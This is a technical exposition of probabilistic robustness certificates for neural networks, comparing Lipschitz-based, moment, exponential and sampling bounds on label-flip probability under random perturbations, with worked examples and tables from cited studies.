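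Individual components can come much closer to their proven constants. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves a constant of 0.5 for the softmax function. With two equal inputs, raising one slightly and lowering the other by the same amount changes the output by almost exactly half as much, so no smaller constant is valid. In tests on three sizes of Vision Transformer, a transformer for images, the observed values stayed below 0.5. These tests compare a proven constant directly with observed sensitivity, but for only one operation.

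The main difficulty is combining the components. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) explains that the product of layer constants is exact only if each layer amplifies most strongly the change it receives from the layer before. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the product is a valid bound for any activation function with constant 1, so it doesn't use the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. The absolute value function, for example, has the same constant, but its slope can also be −1.

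Small overestimates of each layer's Lipschitz constant also multiply. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* reports that, on its networks, simple formulas for a matrix's norm overestimated each hidden layer's constant by a factor of 4 to 16. This inflated the product over all layers by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, enough to make every certificate vacuous. The paper therefore uses a slower but much tighter method.

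Layer products can be very large for ordinary image networks too. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) computed them for a collection of ResNet-18 networks, a common convolutional design, and found a standard deviation of 1.22 million. Since the products can't be negative, at least one must exceed 2.4 million. With a margin of 10, a constant that large guarantees an unchanged label only within a distance of about 0.000003, but changing one pixel by one of its 255 steps moves the image 0.004. The paper calls its figure a proxy because its shortcut for convolutional layers doesn't always give a true upper bound.

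Training can greatly reduce the constant. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers, each about 45% accurate on CIFAR-10, with proven constants of 15.2 and 7,618.8 for root-mean-square distances. In the Euclidean norm, with 3,072 input values and 10 logits, these constants are about 0.87 and 435. For the faulty camera's perturbations, the conversion would be useful for margins from 0.12 to 0.61 on the first network and from 61 to 307 on the second. A margin of 3 would rule out flips on the first network but give no information on the second. Margins may also differ between the networks, but the first kept more of its accuracy under strong attacks, so it seems to be less sensitive in practice too.

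The true Lipschitz constant usually can't be computed exactly, so researchers bound it from above and below. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants as the upper bound and the largest local sensitivity found on training data as the lower bound. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies heavily compressed language models, describes the same two bounds and calls the upper one significantly loose. Only the upper bound can be used in the flip bound, and a better calculation could lower it by at most the gap between the two.

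Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly wouldn't help for some ordinary networks. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which a standard ResNet-56, a deeper network of the same family, has a margin of 10.2 that falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Since the margin can change by at most √2 times the logit change, any valid Lipschitz constant for that neighbourhood must be at least 10.2/(0.07√2), or about 103. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, light noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a typical size of 0.55, and the bound cL·E‖δ‖/γ is then at least 7.9. For this network and this noise, the conversion can be informative only if it uses a measured mean output change.

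The certificate is more useful for networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. The network Brau and colleagues show alongside the ResNet has a constant of 1 and a certified distance of about 0.24 at the same image, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Its margin is a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but its label is safe over more than three times the distance at which the ResNet's flips. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* tested a CIFAR-10 network trained for this kind of certificate, with a budget of 0.141. Computed in exact arithmetic, the certificate held for 46.1% of test images. Attacks showed that at least 33.4% were vulnerable, and the remaining 20.5% were unresolved. The conversion could add information only for the 53.9% without a certificate, and only where the margin exceeds μ. On the same paper's network for handwritten digits, the certificate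 covered 95.7% of images at a budget of 0.3, so a flip probability could add information for at most 4.3%.

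## How much is lost by using only the mean?

Anyone who averages recorded output changes can also average their squares or exponentials. Markov's inequality turns each average into a bound on the flip probability. For Gaussian noise, the tightest of these bounds can be hundreds of times smaller than the one from the mean.

### Bounds from other averages

Let φ be a strictly increasing function that is never negative. Then cD reaches the margin γ exactly when φ(cD) reaches φ(γ), so Markov's inequality gives

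P(flip) ≤ P(cD ≥ γ) ≤ E[φ(cD)] / φ(γ).

Choosing φ(u) = u gives the Markov flip bound, and choosing φ(u) = u² gives the second-moment bound E[(cD)²]/γ², which falls with the square of the margin. The second-moment bound is smaller than the Markov bound only if γ exceeds E[(cD)²]/E[cD], so the mean gives the better bound at small margins. Higher powers give bounds that fall even faster as the margin grows. *Concentration Inequalities for Markov Jump Processes* (2022) states the inequality for a family of functions and takes the smallest bound in the family. This is valid because all the bounds hold for the same distribution.

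The output change D ignores direction. To take direction into account, let X be the amount by which the noise reduces the winner's lead over its strongest rival. X is negative when the lead grows, and the label flips exactly when X reaches γ. Markov's inequality doesn't apply to X itself, which can be negative, but it does apply to the squared distance between X and its mean:

P(|X − E[X]| ≥ t) ≤ Var(X) / t².

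This is Chebyshev's inequality, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) derives it in this way. It still counts harmless movements, in which the lead grows, along with harmful ones. Cantelli's inequality counts only the harmful ones. If v is the variance of X and γ is greater than E[X], then

P(X ≥ γ) ≤ v / (v + (γ − E[X])²).

The proof applies Markov's inequality to the square of X − E[X] + a, where a is a positive constant. This square has mean v + a². Whenever X − E[X] is at least t = γ − E[X], the square is at least (t + a)², so the probability of this is at most (v + a²)/(t + a)². Choosing a = v/t minimizes the bound, which becomes v/(v + t²).

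Chernoff's method uses an exponential function. For any s > 0,

P(X ≥ γ) ≤ E[e^(sX)] / e^(sγ),

and one then picks the s that makes the right side smallest. The average E[e^(sX)], as a function of s, is the moment generating function of X. As *AltGDmin* (2025) explains, Chebyshev's inequality assumes no particular distribution, while the exponential bounds are much tighter but need an upper limit on the moment generating function. In practice this means assuming, for example, that X is bounded or that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. *CC-Cert* uses an exponential bound too, with an average estimated from samples.

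### A linear score in 3,072 dimensions

A linear classifier with Gaussian noise allows an exact answer. Suppose a two-class classifier computes the score w·x + b for a photograph with 3,072 input values, where the weight vector w has Euclidean norm 1 and the sign of the score decides the class. If the two logits are plus and minus half the score, the margin is the absolute score, cD is the absolute change in the score, and cL is 1. The photograph's score is 0.4, and the camera adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every input value.

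The change in the score is w·δ, a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables. Its mean is zero, and its standard deviation, 0.1 times the norm of w, is 0.1. A flip therefore requires a fall of four standard deviations.

| Bound | What must be known about the noise or its effect | Flip probability at a margin of 0.4 | Margin needed to guarantee 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cL·E‖δ‖/γ | mean noise size | 13.9 | 554 |
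| Markov | mean absolute score change | 0.199 | 7.98 |
| Second moment | mean squared score change | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Cantelli | mean and variance of the signed change | 0.0588 | 0.995 |
| Chernoff | moment generating function | 0.000335 | 0.303 |
| Exact value | whole distribution | 0.0000317 | 0.233 |

The mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, or 0.0798 here, and dividing by 0.4 gives a Markov bound of 0.199. The mean square is 0.01, so the second-moment bound is 0.01/0.16 = 0.0625. Cantelli's inequality gives 0.01/(0.01 + 0.16) = 0.0588. The exponential bound uses E[e^(sX)] = e^(0.005s²) and is smallest at s = 40, where it equals e⁻⁸ = 0.000335.

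The bound from the mean is about 6,300 times the true flip probability, and the exponential bound is about 11 times. Cantelli's inequality barely improves on the second-moment bound. It helps more to use the symmetry of the noise, which is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. This halves the Markov bound to 0.0997 and the second-moment bound to 0.0313.

A power gives a tighter bound here than an exponential does. Lugosi's lecture notes, *Concentration-of-measure inequalities* (2004), include an exercise to prove that, for a non-negative variable, the best power bound is never worse than the best exponential bound. For the absolute score change, the sixteenth power gives a bound of 0.00047 and the best exponential gives 0.00067. Exponentials are more popular because they are easier to handle. For a sum of independent terms, the average of the exponential is a product of one average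 per term, while the sixteenth power of the sum expands into a very long expression.

Using only the mean loses much less for the faulty camera. The Markov bound is 0.123. Using the second moment lowers it to 0.087, and the best whole-number power, the fifth, gives 0.063. No bound from a power or exponential can go below 0.05, because the output change is large enough for a flip in 5% of shots. Averages beyond the mean help most when large output changes are far rarer than moderate ones, as with Gaussian noise, and help little when a fault produces a large change in one shot out of twenty.

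### Where the factor of √d comes from

The largest loss in the table comes from replacing the score change with the norm of the noise. The squared norm is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 0.01 each, so the typical norm is √30.72, or 5.54. The score responds only to the part of the noise along w, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. The typical norm is √3,072, or about 55, times this standard deviation, the same √d factor that separates adversarial from random noise for linear classifiers. The first two rows differ by a further factor of 1.25 because the mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable is slightly smaller than its standard deviation. For images with four times as many input values and the same noise per value, the first bound would double and the others would not change.

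The factor √d is smaller when the perturbations vary along fewer directions. Zhou and colleagues found that, within each task, the features of their prompts varied mainly along four or five directions. They offer this as the reason random changes to prompts did much more damage than random noise did to the image classifiers that Sutton and colleagues tested. If the perturbations also stay within five directions, √d is only about 2.2.

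No calculation that uses only the margin, L and the noise level can remove the √d. For example, another classifier could have a score equal to 0.4 minus the distance from the original photograph. Its score also starts at 0.4 and never changes faster than the input does, so the margin, cL and the noise are unchanged. But the noise moves the photograph by about 5.54, which lowers the score to about −5.1, so practically every draw flips the label. Any valid bound that uses only these numbers must therefore be practically 1.

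### An exponential bound from the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant becomes much more useful once the average effect of the noise is known. Let M be the original winner's lead over its strongest rival after the noise, so that the label flips when M is zero or negative. Between any two noisy inputs, M changes by at most cL times the distance between them. If the noise is Gaussian and independent across input values, with standard deviation σ, then for every t > 0

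P(M ≤ E[M] − t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2c²L²σ²)).

This is Gaussian concentration for Lipschitz functions, applied to M. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, use it to study whether an explanation stays valid after a model changes. Setting t = E[M] gives a flip bound whenever E[M] is positive:

P(flip) ≤ exp(−E[M]² / (2c²L²σ²)).

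The number of input values no longer appears in the bound. For the linear score, E[M] is 0.4 and the bound is again e⁻⁸ = 0.000335. The inequality also covers any non-linear network with the same mean noisy margin and the same cL. To guarantee a flip probability of at most 1%, the mean noisy margin must be at least 3.03 times cLσ.

The flip bound depends on E[M], the mean noisy margin, which can be very different from the clean margin γ. For the classifier that measures distance, γ is 0.4 but E[M] is about −5.1, so the inequality gives no bound on the flip probability. A Lipschitz constant alone guarantees only that E[M] is at least γ − cL·E‖δ‖, and the mean noise size E‖δ‖ reintroduces a factor of √d. The engineer therefore has to know or estimate E[M] separately.

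When E[M] is known, the gain can be very large. For Brau and colleagues' ResNet-56, with its margin of 10.2, the bound from the mean noise size was at least 7.9 under light noise of standard deviation 0.01. If the mean noisy margin were still 10.2, Gaussian concentration would bound the flip probability below 1% for any Lipschitz constant up to about 238. It is doubtful that the network's constant is that small, since the earlier figure of 103 was only a lower limit and the inequality needs a constant that holds wherever the noise can reach.

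The noise also has to be Gaussian or close to it. Hamman and colleagues suggest that similar guarantees could hold for uniform and truncated Gaussian noise. But these guarantees don't hold for all bounded noise. If each pixel randomly moves up or down by a fixed amount, some Lipschitz functions vary more and more as the number of pixels grows.

### What bounded noise allows

McDiarmid's inequality covers any independent noise with a known range, but it is much weaker when L is the only thing known about the classifier. Its bound on how far a function strays from its mean depends on the sum of the squares of the largest changes that each input value can cause on its own. A Lipschitz constant allows each of the d values to cause the full change, so the bound depends on the dimension again. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) rejects McDiarmid's inequality for Lipschitz functions for the related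 reason that the exponent shrinks with the square of the diameter of the input space. It assumes instead that the inputs have a concentration property like the Gaussian one.

The linear score shows how much the extra knowledge matters. With uniform noise between −0.173 and 0.173, which has the same standard deviation of 0.1 as the Gaussian noise, McDiarmid's inequality bounds the flip probability by 0.999, given only that cL is 1. Hoeffding's inequality also uses the weights and gives 0.070. Although this bound is exponential, it is worse than the 0.0625 from the second moment because it uses the range of each term but, as Lugosi points out, does not use the variance. Bernstein's inequality uses both and gives 0.00046 if the weights are equally large for all 3,072 values.

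Zhou and colleagues use both McDiarmid's inequality and Chebyshev's to limit the change in a single output. Each limit adds an allowance for random variation to the mean shift caused by the perturbation. For a module with 4,096 inputs and a failure rate of 5%, the McDiarmid allowance is 174 times the Lipschitz constant times the largest change in any one input. The Chebyshev allowance is 4.5 standard deviations of the output change, and it doesn't require the module to have a Lipschitz constant. The one advantage of McDiarmid's exponential bound is that its allowance grows more slowly with the number of prompts covered at once. Covering 70 prompts together raises the McDiarmid allowance by less than half but multiplies the Chebyshev allowance by more than eight.

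### Linear bounds on the margin

Most networks aren't linear, but linear functions can bound the margin from above and below, and the same inequalities apply to them. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) does this with linear bounds from earlier work on worst-case certificates. For a box in which every pixel may change by at most ε, these methods find a linear function that never exceeds the winner's margin over a chosen rival. A worst-case certificate requires this function to stay positive everywhere in the box. *PROVEN* instead calculates how often it is positive when the noise is random. The true margin is at least as large, so it is positive at least as often.

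Let A be the list of the linear function's coefficients and g its value at the unperturbed image. If the pixels' noise is independent, symmetric and bounded by ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(the winner keeps its lead over this rival) ≥ 1 − exp(−g² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²)).

The worst-case certificate needs g to exceed ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. A 99.99% guarantee needs g to exceed only 4.29ε‖A‖₂. For an image of 784 pixels with equally large coefficients, the second requirement is 6.5 times weaker, so one might hope to certify noise 6.5 times as large. The measured gains were much smaller. These are average results over ten images, for networks with the common ReLU activation and the tighter of two methods for finding linear bounds:

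| Network | Largest ε, worst case | Largest ε, 99.99% guarantee | Largest ε, 5% guarantee | Gain at 99.99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 0.05307 | 78.9% |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 10.6% |

With the looser method, the gain on two large CIFAR-10 networks was only 1.6%, and the column for a 5% guarantee suggests why. Even when the label may flip in 95% of draws, the certified noise hardly increases, so a sharper tail inequality would gain almost nothing. The linear function has to stay below the true lead throughout the box, and it falls further below as the box grows. This looseness is what limits the certificate for the deeper networks.

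Weng and colleagues also treat Gaussian noise, for which the distribution of a linear function is known exactly. But the linear bounds hold only inside the box, and Gaussian noise can leave it. They therefore limit the standard deviation to ε/3, which keeps the noise inside 99.7% of the time for a single pixel. At the largest allowed standard deviation, if the noise is independent across pixels, all 784 pixels of a digit stay inside together in only about 12% of draws. A rigorous guarantee would have to add the other 88% to the failure probability, which would make it too weak to be useful.

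### Certificates for language models

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues applied these inequalities to three open language models with seven to eight billion parameters. The models answered classification questions with a single token while the researchers varied the formatting of the prompts or inserted typos and invisible characters. The study kept only tasks on which the original prompts gave a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) of at least 70%. With few exceptions, the perturbations also had to reduce balanced accuracy by more than one percentage point, so the models are known to be fragile on these tasks.

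The certificate applies to one prompt and measures the margin from the correct class, so it promises a correct answer as well as a stable one. Suppose that nearly all perturbations shift the margin by an amount between two limits, with midpoint m and half-width h. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees a correct answer with probability at least 1 − p if

margin ≥ −m + h√(2κ),

where κ is at least ln(1/p). Perturbations to different parts of the prompt may depend on one another, which plain McDiarmid doesn't allow. In exchange, the theorem assumes that the shifts aren't too concentrated in any small part of the range, and κ grows with the concentration it has to allow for. It also needs a limit on how often the shift falls outside the range. In the experiments, the researchers estimated the range from half of the perturbed prompts and tested the certificate on the other half, so the guarantee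 is only as good as that estimate.

At the 10% failure rate they used, the Hoeffding condition is redundant. The factor √(2κ) is then at least 2.15. If the shifts range from −1 to 1, the condition requires a margin of at least 2.15, and the Bernstein version requires at least 3.51. But any margin above 1 already rules out every error within that range, and the theorem separately assumes that shifts outside it are rare. Kalita and Singh found the same weakness in the Markov bound with a budget. A Chebyshev certificate can do better because it uses the variance. If the mean shift is zero and its standard deviation is 0.2, a margin of 0.63 is enough.

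The Chebyshev version did certify more prompts. The table gives the average percentage of prompts certified, before and after a correction that the researchers call debiasing:

| Model and perturbation | Chebyshev, before | Hoeffding, before | Chebyshev, after | Hoeffding, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, formatting | 7.9 | 0 | 17.4 | 6.9 |
| Olmo, formatting | 8.9 | 3.9 | 36.4 | 17.0 |
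| Qwen, formatting | 9.4 | 0 | 55.7 | 27.4 |
| Llama, text | 20.7 | 4.8 | 29.5 | 6.2 |
| Olmo, text | 8.8 | 2.7 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen, text | 32.4 | 12.4 | 63.8 | 31.0 |

Debiasing predicts the average shift in each logit from the perturbed prompt's features and subtracts it. It needs clean prompts and perturbed versions of them, but no correct answers. The large gains for Qwen suggest that a shifted mean, and not just random variation around it, was preventing many prompts from being certified. Debiasing also lowered balanced accuracy on clean prompts by 1.1% to 16.4% on average, depending on the model and the perturbation.

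Before debiasing, the models' balanced accuracy on perturbed versions of the certified prompts was at least 98.4% in every task, well above the guaranteed 90%. The certificates also missed many safe prompts. On one question-answering task with text perturbations, the Chebyshev version certified 1.4% of Qwen's prompts, although the model's balanced accuracy on perturbed versions of the uncertified prompts was 97.5%.

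## Can the mean be estimated by sampling perturbations?

Yes, but the same samples can be used to count label flips directly, which usually gives a much better guarantee. To estimate the mean output change, an engineer runs the network on many random perturbations and averages the changes in output. The average of a finite sample can fall below the true mean, and a Markov bound computed from it can then fall below the true flip probability, so a valid guarantee has to allow for sampling error.

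### How CC-Cert works

CC-Cert, the 2021 method by Pautov and colleagues, estimates an exponential average instead of the plain mean. For one image and one kind of random transformation, such as a rotation by a random angle, it has four steps:

1. Compute the class probabilities for the unchanged image. Half the gap between the top two is the threshold d. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, d is 0.3.
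2. Compute the class probabilities for n = 200 randomly transformed copies. For each copy, record Z, the largest change in any class probability. A flip requires Z to be at least d.
3. For each of 500 values of t, called temperatures, average e^(tZ) over the copies and divide by e^(td). Keep the smallest result. The temperatures are evenly spaced from 0.0001 to 10,000.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new copies until there are k = 30 results. Take the largest and divide it by 0.9, a safety factor that the paper calls δ.

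Step 3 is Chernoff's method with a sample average in place of the true average. Step 4 guards against sample averages that are too low. For a fixed temperature, the final bound is too low only if all 30 averages fall below 90% of the true value.

An image counts as certified at level ε if the final bound is below ε and the network classifies the unchanged image correctly. Each image needs 6,000 transformed copies, and a run took between 30 and 2,000 seconds on one graphics processor. Pautov and colleagues compared the certified share of 500 test images with the share that the network classified correctly at every point of a grid of transformations, with 20 values per parameter. These are some of their results, in per cent:

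| Images and transformation | Training | Correct on the whole grid | Certified, ε = 10⁻⁴ | Certified, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | ordinary | 58.4 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | ordinary | 91.6 | 69.6 | 62.4 |
| Digits, rotation up to 50° | ordinary | 18.8 | 16.4 | 11.6 |
| Digits, rotation up to 50° | on transformed images | 98.0 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10, scale and brightness | ordinary | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
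| Digits, scale and brightness | ordinary | 13.0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

In most rows the certified share is a little below the grid result, and Pautov and colleagues take this as evidence that their bounds are tight. In the last two rows it is higher, by one image and two images. This can happen because an image fails the grid test if it gets a single wrong label, but it can still be certified if its label flips under a share ε of random transformations. A grid usually includes the extremes of the range, which random draws almost never reach.

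That explanation is less convincing at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Scaling and brightness together have three parameters, because height and width scale separately. If the flips occupy 1% of each parameter's range, a uniform random draw hits one with probability 10⁻⁶. This is 10,000 times the probability the certificate allows, but 6,000 draws would still miss the flips with probability 0.994. If both columns describe the same 500 images, at least three certified images failed on the grid, and their certificates may well be wrong.

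### Rare large changes

The theorem behind CC-Cert bounds the probability that the final result is too low by

(1 / (1 + n(1 − δ)²/C²))^k,

where C is the coefficient of variation of e^(tZ), its standard deviation divided by its mean. The theorem assumes that C is close to one. With the paper's settings, n(1 − δ)² is 2, so the failure probability is at most (1/3)³⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Rare large changes break this assumption. Suppose one transformation in 10,000 changes a class probability by 0.9 and flips the label, and the others change nothing. Once t is large enough for the rare change to dominate the average, C is about 100 and the theorem's bound on the failure probability rises to 0.994, which guarantees almost nothing.

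The failure is also likely, since all 6,000 draws miss the rare change with probability 0.55. Every recorded Z is then zero, so the average of e^(tZ) is 1 at every temperature. With d = 0.3, the estimate at the highest temperature is e⁻³⁰⁰⁰. CC-Cert would therefore certify this image at ε = 10⁻¹⁰, although the true flip probability is a million times higher. The best exponential bound from the true distribution would be 0.088. Computing C from the sample wouldn't reveal the problem, because the sample's coefficient of variation would also be zero.

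The high temperatures add to the risk. At t = 10,000, the final bound is below 10⁻¹⁰ if every sampled change is at least 0.0024 below the threshold. As written, the algorithm can issue its strongest certificate for an image whose sampled changes came very close to the threshold in all 6,000 draws. The theorem also applies to one temperature fixed in advance, but the algorithm chooses the best temperature for each batch after seeing the draws, which lowers the estimates.

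No other analysis of the same 6,000 draws could justify 10⁻¹⁰ without an assumption about the unobserved changes. A classifier that never flips and one that flips once in a million draws would nearly always produce the same data. Ruling out a flip probability of 10⁻¹⁰ with 95% confidence from draws alone would take about 30 billion draws. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns more generally that approximate probabilistic methods can miss harmful perturbations and so overestimate robustness.

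CC-Cert is still in use. In *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, He and Chen (2026) used it to compare networks with at least half of their weights removed. The transformations included adding a smile to a face and fog to a photograph. On one face-recognition network, CC-Cert certified 49 of 100 test images with their training method, compared with 7 with a standard method that removes the smallest weights.

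He and Chen used only 1,000 draws per image, in ten batches of 100, and set ε to 0.001. Even if C is one, the theorem then allows a failure probability of about one in 1,000 per image. Counting label flips couldn't have supported these certificates, because 1,000 draws without a flip only rule out flip probabilities above 0.003. The comparison between networks is probably more reliable than any single certificate, because they evaluated all the networks in the same way. Each transformation also has only one parameter, its strength, which 1,000 draws cover quite densely.

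### Counting flips

Counting the flips among n independently drawn perturbations gives a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the flip probability. At 95% confidence, this limit is the largest flip probability that would produce the observed number of flips or fewer at least 5% of the time. With no flips, it is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. For 6,000 draws, the limit is 0.0005 with no flips and 0.0013 with three.

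The calculation needs the allowance for sampling error, but no margin, Lipschitz constant or assumption about the size of the changes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which studies classifiers that average their predictions over random noise, calls such a correction essential because a certificate computed without it may overstate robustness. The result applies only to the distribution from which the perturbations were drawn. When that distribution is unknown, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes learning a deliberately conservative one.

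The observed share of flips can't exceed the Markov estimate from the same draws, because each flip adds 1 to the count and at least 1 to the sum of the ratios Z/d, while a draw without a flip adds nothing to the count and can't lower the sum. The same holds for the exponential estimate at any temperature. Recording the sizes rather than just counting flips could therefore help only by reducing the allowance for sampling error.

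Hoeffding's inequality gives no such reduction. For the average of n independent values between 0 and 1, it allows an error of √(ln 20/(2n)) at 95% confidence, which is 0.0158 for 6,000 draws. Suppose the average change in the class probabilities is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.3. The upper limit on the mean is then 0.0258, and dividing by 0.3 gives a flip bound of 0.086. If none of the 6,000 draws flipped the label, the alternatives compare as follows:

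| Method | Upper limit on the flip probability |
| --- | --- |
| Markov, mean with a Hoeffding allowance | 0.086 |
| Markov, mean with an empirical Bernstein allowance | 0.039 |
| Markov, if the true mean were known to be 0.01 | 0.033 |
| Flip count | 0.0005 |

The empirical Bernstein allowance uses the sample variance, and the table assumes a standard deviation of 0.01. *MACER* (2020) uses both allowances for a different average, the probability a network assigns to a class under random noise. The better allowance removes most of the sampling error here, but the bound is still far above the flip count because most of the gap comes from Markov's inequality.

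This ordering doesn't depend on the numbers used. Hoeffding's inequality adds an allowance to the observed share of flips when it is applied to the flips directly. If it is applied to Z/d instead, the estimate is at least as high, and the allowance is larger because the range of Z/d is at least 1 whenever a flip is possible. The Clopper–Pearson limit is even tighter when flips are rare.

Counting correct answers could also have been useful for the language models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Their certificates guarantee a correct answer for at least 90% of the perturbed versions of a prompt. If 29 independent perturbed versions all receive correct answers, the count supports the same guarantee with 95% confidence. The study drew 200 text perturbations per prompt, and half of them could have been enough for this, even with up to four wrong answers.

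### Certificates built on counts

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, arrive at something close to a flip count by a different route. They look for the largest number r such that the winner's lead over a chosen rival is at least r in all but a share ε of draws. Since this problem is hard to solve exactly, they only require the lead to be at least r on each of N sampled perturbations. That leaves a linear programme with one unknown, whose solution is the smallest sampled lead. If this lead is not negative and

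N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1),

the chosen rival overtakes the winner with probability at most ε. The conclusion can be wrong with probability at most δ, which here is the allowed failure probability of the sampling.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula requires about 25,000 draws, while a Clopper–Pearson limit would need only about 11,500 draws without a flip. The linear programme gives slightly more information, though, because if the smallest sampled lead is 0.2, the lead stays at or above 0.2 in all but a fraction ε of draws.

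Anderson and Sojoudi compared their sampling method with *PROVEN*, which puts linear bounds on the margin before applying a probability inequality. On ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits, sampling certified noise ranges about 7 to 44 times as large, with the largest gains on larger and deeper networks. The two methods gave much closer results on linear classifiers, where the linear bounds are exact. This suggests that the linear bounds, rather than the probability inequality, limit *PROVEN*. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) combines the two approaches by using samples to tighten the linear bounds. It also accounts for the chance that the samples underestimate the range of the values inside the network.

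More recent methods can use fewer draws by stopping early. *PRoA* (2022) samples until the draws show whether the flip probability is acceptable, or reports that the result is inconclusive. Its inequality resembles Hoeffding's but remains valid when the data determine when to stop. An ordinary confidence limit isn't valid in that case, because checking it after every draw gives many chances to stop when the estimate happens to look good.

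*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers two corrections for repeated checks. One divides the permitted error probability among all the planned checks and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval at each. The other uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value simultaneously with the stated probability. Under the paper's default settings, a single check planned in advance needs 459 draws without a failure to conclude that a failure probability is at most 1%, with a 1% chance of error. Checking after every draw raises this number to about 1,520 with the divided intervals and about 850 with the confidence sequence.

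They applied the method to compiled networks, which are versions translated into faster code, and counted how often each compiled network and its original gave different labels to the same randomly perturbed input. When the two were allowed to disagree on one input in 1,000, the method accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided. In a separate test of label stability under noise, an earlier sampling method needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as this one.

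### When the sizes are worth recording

Pautov and colleagues compared CC-Cert with counting label flips. They point out that a Clopper–Pearson limit of 10⁻⁴ takes at least 10,000 draws, and that on rotated digits CC-Cert gave better bounds with fewer samples. They attribute this to the extra information in the sizes of the changes, which is a reasonable intuition. If 200 draws all change the class probabilities by about 0.01, and the threshold is 0.3, the image seems safer than one whose changes reach 0.29, but the flip count is zero for both.

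Turning this difference into a smaller guaranteed probability requires some knowledge of the perturbations outside the sample. CC-Cert gets that knowledge from the assumption about C. RoMA, an older method, instead assumes a normal distribution. It records the highest probability the model gives to any wrong class on each perturbed input, tests whether these values look normal, transforms them if they don't, and computes the failure probability from the fitted normal distribution. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes RoMA for certifying AI systems under safety regulation.

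RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. When random typing errors were added to a language model's input, the values often failed the normality test, which removes the formal guarantee. Even so, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values in two exhaustive checks.

This accuracy is not enough for assessing very rare failures. Levy and Perl give the example of an automatic braking system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹, and an error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times larger than that. A normality test on a few thousand values mainly checks the middle of the distribution, whereas the failure probability depends on its far tail. Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance. For an error of at most 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it requires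 about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. Counting failures directly would take about 4.6 billion samples without a failure to show, at the same confidence, that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁹.

Using the sizes of the sampled margins is safer with a proven Lipschitz constant. Gaussian concentration then gives a flip bound that shrinks exponentially with the square of the mean noisy margin, and it limits how far the sample average can be from that mean. Suppose the linear score of 0.4 has a standard deviation of 0.1 under noise, and 100 noisy draws give an average margin of 0.4. With 95% confidence, the true mean is at least 0.376, so the flip probability is at most 0.0009. Counting zero flips in the same 100 draws gives an upper bound of only 0.03. At a score of 1.0, the bound from the average would be about 2 × 10⁻²¹, which no feasible count could match. The method needs Gaussian noise and a Lipschitz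 constant that is small enough relative to the margin, and the constants of many ordinary networks are too large.

The sizes can also guide the sampling. Subset simulation finds the tenth of perturbations that come closest to a flip, draws new ones around them, and repeats. This splits a flip probability of one in a million into six steps with a probability of one in ten each, and each step needs only a moderate number of draws. *SCARCE* (2026) compares its own rare-event method with subset simulation on handwritten digits, using a million random perturbations per image as the reference. Such methods normally give estimates rather than guaranteed upper limits, and they can miss flips that lie far from the perturbations selected at each step.

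The plain mean is still useful when counting is impossible. An engineer may have only a recorded average, or may have calculated an upper bound on the mean from a Lipschitz constant and the noise level without running the network. Sampling perturbations of every new input may also be too slow. Kalita and Singh avoid that sampling by calibrating thresholds on other inputs.

The mean can also be used in training. A small adjustment to a network's weights usually leaves the number of flips unchanged, so the count doesn't indicate which adjustments help. The ratio Z/d does change, and its mean is the Markov bound. He and Chen penalise a smooth function of nearly the same ratio during training. Without this penalty, the certified share of face images on one of their compressed networks fell from 74% to 66%.

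## How close do the bounds come to measured flip rates?

Sampling perturbations of every new image takes time. Kalita and Singh tested bounds that avoid this sampling by combining the new image's margin with measurements from other images. On average, the Markov bound was about nine times the measured flip rate, and the closest bound was about four times that rate.

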